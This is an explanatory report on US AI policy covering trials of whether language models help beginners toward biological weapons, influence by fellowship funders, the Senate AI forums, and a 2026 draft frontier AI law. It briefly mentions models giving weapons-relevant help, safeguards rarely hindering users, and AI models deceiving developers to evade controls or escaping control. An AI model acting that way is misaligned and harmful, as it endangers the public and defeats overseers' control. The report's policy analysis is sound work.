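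The sharpest change came when Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that three models from 2024 could already guide a motivated user toward a biological weapon. They thought other safety assessments relied too much on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people usually learn by working beside an expert, and that models could put more of this skill into words than those assessments assumed.

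This does not contradict RAND's null result, which concerned older models. But Brent and McKelvey based their claim on their own conversations with the models, and did not compare people who had a model with people who didn't. Good answers are evidence that a model can provide accurate information, but an expert judging those answers can't show that a beginner could use them. RAND published the paper as an "expert insight", and it is closer to the interim report than to the January experiment.

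Two studies from February 2026 tested beginners directly. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), mainly from the AI company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio, gave 57 people difficult biology problems to solve on a computer. Accuracy was about 5 percent for people with only the internet and just over 17 percent for people with language models, somewhat more than three times as high. The researchers reported that people with language models were 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

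Beginners with models also beat experts on three of the four tests for which the researchers had expert scores. The experts could not use models and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may overstate the beginners' advantage. The models often scored higher alone than with a beginner's help. Nearly 90 percent of participants with models gave no sign that safeguards had hindered them, although this figure seems to include people who never mentioned safeguards.

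Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the other study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, in a real laboratory. They randomly divided 153 beginners into a group with language models and the internet and a group with only the internet. The participants had eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to attempt five tasks that together resembled the work of making a virus. Four people with models (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6 percent), a difference too small to show that either group did better.

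The models did seem to help with parts of the work. The group with models got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. About 69 percent of that group grew cells successfully, compared with 55 percent of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show a beginner how to handle equipment.

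This trial was also too small, because the researchers had expected far more people to finish, with completion rates of about 19 and 40 percent. If models had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the rate from 6.6 to about 12 percent, the trial would have had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by leading AI companies, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance and assessed the results without knowing who had used a model, which limits how much a funder's hopes could have affected the findings.

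The two 2026 studies used many of the same models, so their results probably differ because their tasks did. A model can give a beginner much of the information needed to answer a question, but it can't provide manual skill or eight weeks of practice.

At least one AI company has acted on less certain evidence. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's own trials found that Claude Opus 4 gave beginners notable help with acquiring biological weapons, which contributed to the company's decision to apply stricter safeguards to the model. Participants in the laboratory trial could use the same model, but it did not significantly raise their completion rate. Both judgments are defensible, since a company that waited for proof of harm might act too late.

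### Why a null result expires

In RAND's experiment, teams gained no detectable advantage from two models available in the summer of 2023. The experiment did not measure how far those models were from being useful, as Mouton and colleagues acknowledged. Without that measurement, nobody can predict from the result whether later models will be useful. Mouton said that future models might close the gap, DailyAI reported.

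The gap in knowledge closed quickly. Zhang and colleagues report that by 2025 the best model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on a test of practical problems in their own fields. Because users also improve as they become familiar with the technology, and better tools can make the same model more helpful, Hong and colleagues warn against treating their own result as an estimate of the worst case.

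Evidence that a model does help should last longer than a null result, because newer models seldom lose knowledge that older ones had, although companies can add safeguards that make it harder to reach. Officials should treat a null result as applying only to the models tested, as they were on that date, and repeat the test when better ones appear.

### Policy ahead of the evidence

Biden's order, issued three months before RAND finished its comparison, required developers to report tests related to biological weapons. Requiring reports before the evidence was in was easier to justify than a ban would have been, because the reports could help show whether the danger was real. The White House kept the requirement after RAND's null result. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, apparently for unrelated reasons, shortly before the evidence grew more worrying. Anthropic had not yet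 tightened its safeguards, and neither of the 2026 studies had come out.

Waiting for academic peer review would have made the timing worse. RAND's teams were still using the models in late September 2023, and the results came out four months later. The paper on the laboratory trial came out about six months after the last session, and two new models were released while the trial was still running. Journal review could easily have added several months to either study. The House committee acknowledged part of this problem in its letter, warning that developing proper tests for successive generations of models "could itself take years".

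Faster checks could give the committee much of what it wanted. Researchers can register their plans in advance, keep scorers from knowing which participants used a model, name the models, and ask independent experts to examine the data. The laboratory trial did the first three. RAND did not name its models, and most of the reviewers it chose were its own people.

The time these studies take is harder to reduce. RAND's 45 participants could have spent up to 3,600 hours on their plans, and the beginners in the laboratory trial worked for about 23,000 hours, so nobody will repeat either study for every new model. A permanent testing body such as NIST could save some of that effort by keeping the same tasks and reusing the results of people who had only the internet, since people's abilities change much more slowly than the models do.

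## Fellows placed in government and the donors who pay them

A congressional office that receives a study like RAND's has to decide how much weight to give a null result from 12 teams. The person best able to judge is often a policy fellow, who is paid from outside Congress. Foundations and technology companies both fund such fellows, and critics accuse both of buying influence over AI policy.

### What fellows do

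Fellows mostly do what other staff do. They read bills, follow the news, meet people with a stake in a bill and advise their colleagues, according to *Application & Fellowship Resources*, a guide from TechCongress, a nonprofit that places technologists in Congress. Some write letters demanding information from agencies or companies, or help organize hearings, which usually includes looking for witnesses.

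In *Day in the Life of a TechCongress Fellow*, Schönander describes helping a Senate committee develop legislation. He read Congressional Research Service reports to learn how a program worked, brought in outside experts to answer questions, and wrote and revised the text. A fellow in this position supplies expertise and also helps choose which other experts the committee hears.

Ryan Nesselrodt, a physicist who advised Representative John Garamendi, had one or two meetings on a light day and 10 or 11 on a busy one, according to APS News' *Applying physics to national security on Capitol Hill* (2026). Nickelson explains in *A Day in the Life of a TechCongress Fellow* that how much freedom a fellow has depends on the member and the senior aides. Victoria Houed, who worked in the House speaker's office, told Roll Call that seniority and committee seats mattered more than good ideas (*Trading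 startups for statutes*, 2026). TechCongress warns applicants that fellows rarely get a bill passed during their term.

### Four programs compared

The comparison below covers Horizon, TechCongress, a group of AI fellows run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), and a course at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a right-of-center think tank. Horizon's numbers come from the Horizon Institute for Public Service's job advertisement, *Senior Program Associate*, and its pay figures from Grantable's *Horizon Fellowship*. The AAAS details come from Bordelon's (2023) Politico article, *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*, and the FAI details from its *Conservative AI Policy Fellowship* page.

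| | Horizon | TechCongress | AAAS AI fellows | FAI course |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size | More than 80 since 2022, plus 35 in 2026 | 140 since 2016, including about 15 in 2026 | Six in the first group, in 2023 | 20 in summer 2026 |
| Where they work | Congress, agencies and think tanks | Congress | Congress | Their existing jobs |
| Selection | Horizon selects and trains fellows, then introduces them to hosts | Anonymous first review, then interviews; fellows find a host | AAAS selects | FAI selects conservative policy professionals |
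| Who pays them | Horizon: $113,000 a year, or $75,000 for junior fellows | TechCongress, through a stipend | AAAS, partly with company money | Their employers; FAI offers $1,500 |
| Known funders | Mainly foundations, above all Good Ventures | Foundations such as Knight, Ford and Packard | Five AI companies (about 35 percent), foundations, nonprofits and individuals | Not named on the program's page |

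The AAAS group began with Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who still advised Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI. In July 2023 he told the head of AAAS over dinner that the next regular class of fellows would arrive too late for the debate on AI legislation. He then asked friends who ran technology companies to contribute money. By October, six fellows were working in Senate offices, with support from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia.

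AAAS told Bordelon that the companies had no say in who became a fellow or where fellows worked. That is an important safeguard, but Mundie, who had ties to two of the companies, had already influenced the program's subject and timing. He said the idea was his own and that he had not discussed it with any company he worked with. AAAS has kept the program under a new name, the Legislative Branch Cohort in AI, according to Vanderbilt University School of Medicine (2025).

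TechCongress started with money from Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, but its founder, Travis Moore, told Bordelon that it no longer takes corporate donations. Moore also considers it a red flag when an applicant wants to work only on AI. FAI's course takes a few hours a week for eight weeks and has trained aides to several Republican senators. FAI now calls it the *Super Intelligence Policy Fellowship*, after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The R Street Institute runs a similar six-week course, the *Congressional Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy*, and says it teaches AI policy "through a market-oriented lens".

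The programs are linked by funding and by the offices that host their fellows. Horizon gave AAAS $150,000 to help launch its AI group and has given TechCongress $240,000, according to Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Senator Mike Rounds had a Horizon fellow and an AAAS fellow in the fall of 2023 and has a TechCongress fellow in 2026, according to TechCongress' *Where They're Serving*.

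### Politico's investigation of Horizon

In October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, also by Bordelon. It reported that Open Philanthropy had effectively created Horizon in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for its first fellows. Horizon fellows worked for the three senators helping Majority Leader Chuck Schumer with AI legislation, and for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licensing AI developers. Blumenthal's fellow had come directly from OpenAI.

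Critics said the fellows would make Congress worry about human extinction and neglect present harms such as biased software. They also said the funder, Open Philanthropy, had a financial motive. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that licensing would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from smaller competitors. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its main donor had invested in Anthropic.

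The financial charge is the weaker of the two. OpenAI's chief executive favored licensing, but Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed it that June because it "looks like picking winners". If the network existed to win licensing for Anthropic, the company was arguing against its own interests. Open Philanthropy also said that rules aimed at the most powerful models would mainly burden large companies, though many experts disputed that.

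The charge about priorities is harder to dismiss. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said that Horizon did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for belief in long-term risks or direct fellows to particular offices. But Politico found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks". Open Philanthropy also said in the document that the program valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Selecting people for their interest in a subject can have a similar effect to screening their opinions, because people who consider catastrophic risk nonsense are less likely to apply to work on it.

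Some fellows disagree with the funder anyway. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that several have published essays that criticize apocalyptic arguments about AI or oppose heavy regulation. By 2025 Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, which is good evidence that it is not partisan. This does not settle the dispute over priorities, because people within each party disagree about catastrophic risk.

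The offices that host the fellows also make the final decisions. A spokesperson for Senator Martin Heinrich said his fellow always worked under senior aides, and Senator Todd Young's office said its fellow had only limited involvement in AI policy. Blumenthal's office would not say whether his fellow was working on the licensing plan.

### Senator Cruz's letters

In July 2024, Senator Ted Cruz took up the issue at federal agencies. He wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the National Science Foundation, and the Departments of Commerce and Transportation, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin. Officials*. President Biden's AI order had given agencies more than 100 tasks. The White House said agencies had completed all those due within 180 days, yet they had hired only 150 people for AI roles. Cruz wanted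 to know who had done the work, and suspected that outside groups had lent staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA).

His letter to Commerce (2024) asked for the title, office and duties of each person on loan, and a copy of the written agreement. Those requests were reasonable, because agencies do not have to report IPA assignments to the government's central personnel office. But the letter gave little evidence for its claim that large AI companies were influencing policy "from the inside". The funders of lent staff it named were two individuals, Moskovitz and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, rather than companies. It also named two officials who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but having worked for a company is a weaker tie than being paid by it now.

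The Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) covers staff loans like Buchanan's to the White House, but not fellows in the offices of members of Congress. Politico and the Washington Examiner both mistakenly wrote that it lets nonprofits pay fellows in Congress.

Cruz's own committee, Senate Commerce, has benefited from outside programs. It hired one of its Horizon fellows full time, according to Politico. FAI's list of course participants includes three of the committee's staff, including its general counsel. Congress pays those three, so any conflict is much smaller than if FAI paid them. But anyone who worries about what Horizon teaches its fellows has similar reason to ask who paid for FAI's course.

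### Company money and campaign groups

Companies fund policy advice in many ways. Google's *Summer 2026 U.S. Host Organizations* lists FAI, R Street and ITIF among the hosts of its policy fellowship, along with trade associations and groups further to the left. The Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* reports that Google and Microsoft back Stanford's AI institute. In 2023 the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation had two technology fellows, one "presented by" Google and the other by Facebook. Zach Graves, who then led FAI, told Bordelon that this was "almost certainly" unethical.

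The crypto industry has a close parallel to Horizon. Cryptonewz (2026) reported that a group backed by large crypto companies placed a crypto policy specialist with Representative Ritchie Torres. The specialist had previously worked on a bitcoin-mining company's government relations team.

Companies and their lobbyists also pay for travel. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reported that a technology industry nonprofit flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin in 2026 to meet companies that wanted Congress to override state AI laws. Some of the aides worked for the leaders of the House Democrats' AI task force. Another group, whose members include many AI lobbyists, took aides to San Francisco, Los Angeles and London, according to Sludge's *AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips* (2026).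 Stanford's boot camp also pays for flights. Professors do most of the teaching there, whereas the Austin trip consisted of meetings with companies that were lobbying on the subject.

Far more money goes into elections than into fellowships. AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterms, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). That would pay nearly 1,600 fellows for a year at Horizon's rate. Much of the money went to super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI* (2026) reported that super PACs focused on AI had spent $43.3 million on congressional races by June.

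Some campaign groups look like research organizations. Congressional committees and the White House have quoted Nathan Leamer as director of the Digital First Project, which says it works to expand internet access and promote market-friendly policy. Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy that created it* found that the project was part of the nonprofit American Resolve, not a separate legal entity. A vice president of the political consulting firm Targeted Victory had set up American Resolve, and more than three-quarters of the nonprofit's spending in 2022 and 2023 went to that firm. Leamer now also runs Build American AI, the advocacy arm of Leading the Future, a super PAC network with industry funding.

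Leamer replied that Transformer had its own ideological funders, including Open Philanthropy. This is a fair point, and readers of Transformer's AI reporting should know it. But Transformer publishes a list of its donors, and Leamer did not provide one for any of his three organizations.

Anthropic's side has attracted similar scrutiny. In September 2026, the Washington Examiner reported that the company's allies were behind groups that warn about AI's harms (Crozier, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*). Anthropic also made a large donation to a political group that competes with one OpenAI's side supports (Pigman, *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington*).

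The Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, published a report in 2026 on donors around Coefficient Giving. The report put their spending at $5.9 billion, according to a *New York Post* article. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* criticized that article as deceptive. Of the $5.9 billion, $611 million, about a tenth, went to candidates, undisclosed-donor groups and AI safety organizations, and even that amount combines campaign donations with research grants. The Bull Moose Project's president is another graduate of FAI's course.

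### Funding and control

A funder may pay for work without directing it. Michael Page, a former OpenAI lawyer, suggested a useful test during an argument over whether Leading the Future, which OpenAI executives help fund, speaks for OpenAI. The newsletter Obsolete reported that OpenAI employees had argued that people should judge the company by its own public statements and actions. Page asked instead whether Leading the Future would exist in its present form without Chris Lehane, an OpenAI executive, and whether Lehane could shut it down. He believed the answers were no and yes, respectively, but said he might be wrong.

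By Page's test, Open Philanthropy had considerable power over Horizon in 2022, since Horizon might not have existed without it. Its power now is less clear, because Zwetsloot did not tell Politico what share of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Good Ventures, the same couple's foundation, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, according to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, so the couple could probably have forced deep cuts. But they could not have told a fellow what to write in a senator's bill, because the fellow's supervisor worked for the senator.

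The five companies had less power over the AAAS group, which got most of its money elsewhere, but they had a more direct financial interest in AI legislation. TechCongress gets its funding from several foundations, none of which sells AI. Targeted Victory had the most control of any funder or founder here, because its own people set up and ran American Resolve and the firm received most of what American Resolve spent.

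Leading the Future and the group Anthropic supports are easier to judge, because both openly try to influence elections. However, the word "allies" in the *Examiner*'s headline could mean anything from a shared opinion to a controlling donor. Whether critics are writing about an Anthropic ally or Leading the Future, they should have to show who could stop the money and what that person wanted in return.

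### Whether fellows change bills or donors change findings

Fellows clearly work on legislation. Houed worked on a broadband bill and helped write an antitrust report on digital markets, and Schönander helped draft proposals to renew a multibillion-dollar research program for small businesses. It is much harder to show that a bill would have been different without them.

The best-known AI example is the GAIN AI Act, a bill on chip exports that Senator Jim Banks introduced in August 2025, after hosting a Horizon fellow. While the fellow was there, Banks's office also wrote letters with Senator Elizabeth Warren about Nvidia's dealings with China. Critics saw a connection because many effective altruists support chip export controls. Banks's office did not respond when the *Examiner* asked whether the fellow had shaped the bill. Many Republicans wanted stricter chip controls, and Banks may have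 chosen the fellow because he was already interested in the issue. The timing is consistent with the fellow having influenced the bill, but no draft or witness shows what the fellow contributed.

A researcher could better estimate the effect of fellows by using Horizon's matching process. Most fellows receive several offers and choose among them, according to Opportunity Desk. The offices they turn down wanted the same person, so they would make a reasonable comparison group. If the offices that got fellows later introduced more bills on AI risk than the offices that were turned down, the fellows would probably be part of the reason.

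RAND told Politico that its rules prevent funders from influencing its analysis, and Georgetown's security center said it had complete independence over its research and recommendations. Any think tank would say this, but RAND's null result on biological weapons and the Georgetown researchers' advice against broad chip controls are some evidence that these claims are true.

A donor can have a large effect without changing any finding, by deciding which researchers can afford to keep working. Company gifts to Stanford and foundation grants to RAND can change which reports exist in this way. Measuring the effect would require comparing a think tank's subjects and positions before and after a large grant, and with those of similar think tanks that did not get one.

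Fellows' future employers may influence them as much as their current funders do. About a third of TechCongress fellows go to industry, mostly in policy roles, and another third go to think tanks and other nonprofits. Fellows may avoid offending an AI company, or a think tank that Coefficient Giving supports, if they hope to work there. Moore told Bordelon in 2023 that two-thirds of fellows wanted to stay in Congress but fewer than a third could. Creating more permanent jobs in Congress would reduce this pressure.

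### What people have to disclose

House rules require witnesses from outside government to disclose related federal grants, federal contracts and payments from foreign governments, but not private donors. O'Neil, for example, told the House Judiciary Committee that the Daily Signal Institute was privately supported and received no government money. A think tank that gets most of its income from an AI company could testify about AI without naming the company and still comply.

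Congressional fellows must follow House and Senate ethics rules, including limits on gifts and on payments for speeches. TechCongress also makes its fellows sign a statement that they have no conflict of interest, and the government may require them to disclose their finances. These rules concern the fellow's own interests and don't reveal who funds the program. David Skaggs, a former chair of the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, told Politico that the public should know who the funders are. He compared Horizon to an imaginary foundation that placed foreign policy experts in Congress on behalf of a pro-Israel lobbying group.

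Think tanks and advocacy groups usually do not have to name their donors publicly, but private foundations must publish the grants they make, so anyone can look up what Good Ventures gave Horizon. This makes foundation money much easier to trace than most company money, and critics may find more of it even where companies give more. Some donors also give through intermediaries such as the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes on money from wealthy technology donors. It gave Horizon $6.5 million in 2022 and listed the grant's purpose only as "Education".

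A separate law, the Foreign Agents Registration Act, covers foreign groups. In late 2024 Cruz asked the Justice Department to investigate whether the British nonprofit Centre for the Governance of AI should have registered under it, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024). American think tanks have no comparable duty to register when they brief congressional staff on their research.

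Private advice can escape all of these rules. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott of RAND emailed a detailed proposal for licensing AI to several people at a network of policy groups. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, and asked the email's recipients to "keep this document and attribution off the public internet". RAND explained that the proposal was not yet final. Alstott described it as "not a RAND report", so RAND's normal practice of naming a publication's funders did not apply.

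Congress could close part of the gap by listing each office's fellows, the subjects they work on and the programs that pay them. TechCongress already publishes most of this information for its fellows. The list would be more useful if each program also named its donors, including the original source of any money that came through an intermediary.

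## From the Senate's 2023 AI forums to the draft AI law of 2026

Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer also took private advice on AI, on a much larger scale. Between September and December 2023 he held nine closed meetings, called AI Insight Forums, because he thought traditional committee hearings were not enough for the subject. *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023) records who came and what they said afterwards.

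### Who came to the forums

Schumer hosted the series with another Democrat, Martin Heinrich, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. The four invited the guests. Horizon fellows were working for Heinrich, Rounds and Young at the time.

More than 65 senators came to the first forum on September 13 to hear 22 guests, but they could not ask questions. Later forums lasted two or three hours and drew far fewer senators. Schumer opened with a short speech and some questions, and guests raised their hands to speak. Guests spoke more freely than they would have at a hearing, but they had little time. At the fourth forum, 16 people shared two hours, or seven and a half minutes each. Dominique Harrison, who studies technology and racial equity, did not get another turn to discuss bias in lending, but several people told Miller that the head of the facial recognition company Clearview AI spoke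 a great deal.

Fortune (2023) counted 165 guests, but two people came twice, so there were 163. The table groups the 143 places at the second through ninth forums, using Miller's attendance lists. Some guests fit more than one group, so each figure could be off by a few.

| Guest's main affiliation | Forums 2 to 9 | Risk forum | National security forum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Companies, investors and trade groups | 58 | 7 | 11 |
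| Think tanks | 23 | 3 | 5 |
| Universities | 19 | 4 | 0 |
| Unions | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| Other nonprofits | 23 | 2 | 1 |
| Officials, former officials and individuals | 7 | 0 | 3 |

About 60 percent of the guests at the first forum came from well-known technology companies. Counting that forum, industry had roughly 43 percent of the places in the series. The charge that industry dominated is fair for the first forum, which got the most attention, and for the one on national security. It is less fair for the rest, although industry was the largest group overall. At the third forum, on jobs, five union leaders outnumbered the four guests from industry. Universities had about 13 percent of the places at the later forums, well above Dye's figure for their share of witnesses at an average hearing.

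Senator Elizabeth Warren called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent". The German Marshall Fund's *Taking Stock of the First AI Insight Forum* argued that prepared remarks by chief executives would be of limited use without dialogue. Schumer answered that the forums would "supercharge" the work of committees, not replace it. Any bill would still go through a committee. His office published guests' written statements but not transcripts.

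That is a reasonable defense of private meetings, but secrecy made it hard to check what the hosts said about them. On the day of the seventh forum, Young said there had been no very significant disagreements so far, though he expected some over labor. At that forum, the actors' union asked for a federal right to control the use of a person's voice and likeness, and the film studios' trade group wanted narrower protections. Schumer often mentioned that every guest at the first forum had raised a hand when he asked whether government should play a role in regulating AI, but almost anyone could agree to something that broad.

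### The risk forum and the Senate roadmap

The eighth forum, on December 6, dealt with catastrophic risk. Schumer gave each of the 17 guests 30 seconds to state their "p(doom)", the probability that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks) would end in disaster. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risk of losing control of AI, said at least 10 percent. Hodan Omaar of ITIF compared the risk to other unproven ones, such as physicists creating a black hole.

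Some guests answered zero. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Miller that these were almost exactly the people with a financial interest. Nobody outside the room can check this. Other guests raised the opposite suspicion, that companies exaggerate the danger to win rules that keep out competitors, but the group quickly rejected it. Russell also said that nobody claimed to know how to keep such systems under control, which seems more useful for senators to know than 17 guesses at a probability.

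Afterwards Rounds said the group was considering "five or six" bills but would not name them, according to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023). In May 2024 the four hosts published a roadmap that asked committees to write the bills. To study catastrophic risk further, committees were to define artificial general intelligence better, assess how likely and how dangerous it was, and work out when the government should require tests before a model's release. The roadmap contained nothing like the six-month pause in training that Russell and Yoshua Bengio, another guest, had called for in March 2023.

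The roadmap was more specific about funding. It called for at least $32 billion a year for AI research outside defense and supported the CREATE AI Act. The $32 billion figure came from the 2021 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, whose chair, Eric Schmidt, attended two of the forums. Both proposals existed before the forums began, though the forums may have built support for them.

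The House used a 24-member task force led by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu. Its December 2024 report made 89 recommendations and favored gradual rules, written mostly by existing agencies, over one comprehensive law. The report had a more visible effect on later legislation than the Senate roadmap did. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* traces to the task force's recommendations the part of the 2026 draft law that gives a legal basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the current name of the US AI Safety Institute.

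### What the draft law would require

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on June 4, 2026. Much of the 269-page draft deals with jobs, education, cybersecurity and research, and it incorporates several earlier bipartisan bills, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). Its safety rules cover "frontier models", which the draft defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold Biden's executive order used. Most of the duties apply only if the developer had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

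The draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would require these large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable danger that a model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in one of several ways, such as helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Developers would also have to publish a report on each new model by the time they release it, and tell CAISI about serious safety incidents within 15 days. Fines could reach $1 million a day for each violation.

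Every six months, each large developer would also have to hire an independent verification organization, a private auditor licensed by CAISI. The auditor would check whether the company was obeying the law and whether its precautions were good enough.

The draft counts precautions as good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the size and probability of both. A model expected to cure several diseases could therefore pass despite a substantial chance of causing a disaster. Auditors would also have to estimate quantities on which the guests at Schumer's risk forum disagreed widely. If an auditor recommends changes, the developer must report what, if anything, it has done to carry them out. The draft lets CAISI write rules about mandatory corrections but does not itself require any corrections.

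CAISI would get up to $100 million a year, up from $15 million now, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The increase matters because CAISI would have to judge the auditors' methods, which takes much of the same expertise as judging the models. But the center's legal basis and the developers' transparency duties would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

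If introduced as a single bill, the draft would have gone to as many as eight committees, so its authors split it up. The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte introduced on July 23 with five cosponsors, including Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November, Saxena reported.

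### From California's expert report to Congress

Trahan's office says the draft's transparency rules would turn frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois into national standards. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the draft with the state laws and found that the main definitions and duties closely match. The draft's deadline for reporting incidents suggests that it follows California in particular, because the draft and California's law, SB 53, both allow 15 days, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours.

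SB 53, in turn, followed a report by academics. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Scott Wiener's broader AI bill in September 2024, he asked a group of experts for advice on regulating the most capable models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. They published a draft in March 2025 and the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, that June. The report recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that governments collect reports of incidents, and that the law protect whistleblowers.

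Wiener's new bill, SB 53, already protected whistleblowers. In July, after the final report, he added duties to publish safety plans and report incidents. The finished law's opening section endorses the group's principles. The evidence of influence is stronger here than in most of the earlier cases, because the report came first, the added duties match its advice, and the law mentions the group.

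In the report, the experts also favored outside assessment of models and legal protection for researchers who test them for flaws, but California's SB 53 requires neither. Academics did not invent the safety plans that the law does require. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published such plans voluntarily.

California might well have passed some transparency law without the report. The report probably mattered most to Newsom, who could sign a bill that followed the advice of experts he had chosen. This use of the report was partly symbolic, but the experts' advice also affected the bill's contents.

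The report relied heavily on history, such as how tobacco companies hid what they knew about smoking. It did not test whether publishing a safety plan makes an AI developer more careful. The historical evidence is enough to justify requiring disclosure, which places little burden on developers and produces evidence for later decisions, but it would be weak support for claiming that disclosure makes AI safe.

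The federal draft also changed some of what it borrowed. Under California's law, a model that deceives its developer to evade controls can count as a safety incident. The draft leaves this out, although it does count any loss of control over a model. But companies would have to report incidents even if no one had been hurt, so the draft could catch more near misses.

### Who thought of licensed auditors

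The licensed auditors have a different origin, in a paper by Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) argues that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, while leaving the rules to industry would be undemocratic. It proposes that the government set the goals and license private regulators, which companies would have to hire and which would compete to find the best methods. Hadfield and Clark published a first version in 2019, two years before Anthropic was founded.

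The nonprofit Fathom turned a similar idea into legislation. Fathom (2025) proposed private "Multi-Stakeholder Regulatory Organizations" in a letter that May and planned to start with state laws. Fathom later adopted the name used in the draft. Connecticut has since authorized a pilot, which Hadfield praised in a Fathom press release.

Fathom's op-ed in the Washington Examiner, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, says the federal draft builds on a model that its author and colleagues developed "a decade ago". Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* says the group spent two years developing the model, which is more plausible because its first report came out in 2024. The exaggeration does not undermine the claim that the draft builds on Fathom's model. Outside audits are a common idea, and Illinois requires them without licensing the auditors. Fathom's model and the draft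 share a more unusual combination of government licensing, a choice of auditors and freedom over methods. Congress might still have proposed audits without Fathom, but probably not with this combination.

This seems to be the clearest case of outside research changing the text, but it is also the least tested idea in the draft. By June 2026, no state had enough experience with licensed AI auditors to show that they worked. Because developers choose and pay their own auditors, auditors may compete to be lenient. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis. The draft tries to prevent this by requiring auditors to prove their independence from the AI industry, and by revoking an auditor's license if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected. Whether these measures work depends on CAISI noticing problems, ideally before they lead to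 a disaster.

### What companies wrote for themselves

Anthropic and OpenAI also helped shape the New York and Illinois laws, according to the journalist Rebecca Kern, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). She expects companies to resist a federal bill less if it is modeled on state laws they have already negotiated. Chris Lehane of OpenAI called this approach "reverse federalism". When Congress copies such a law, it therefore copies the companies' compromises along with the professors' advice, and readers can't distinguish the two from the text alone.

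Anthropic also wrote its own bill, which Politico published on October 16, 2026. It borrows language from California's laws, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The bill would require large developers to test their models, publish safety plans, report major incidents and accept regular outside reviews, much like the Obernolte and Trahan draft.

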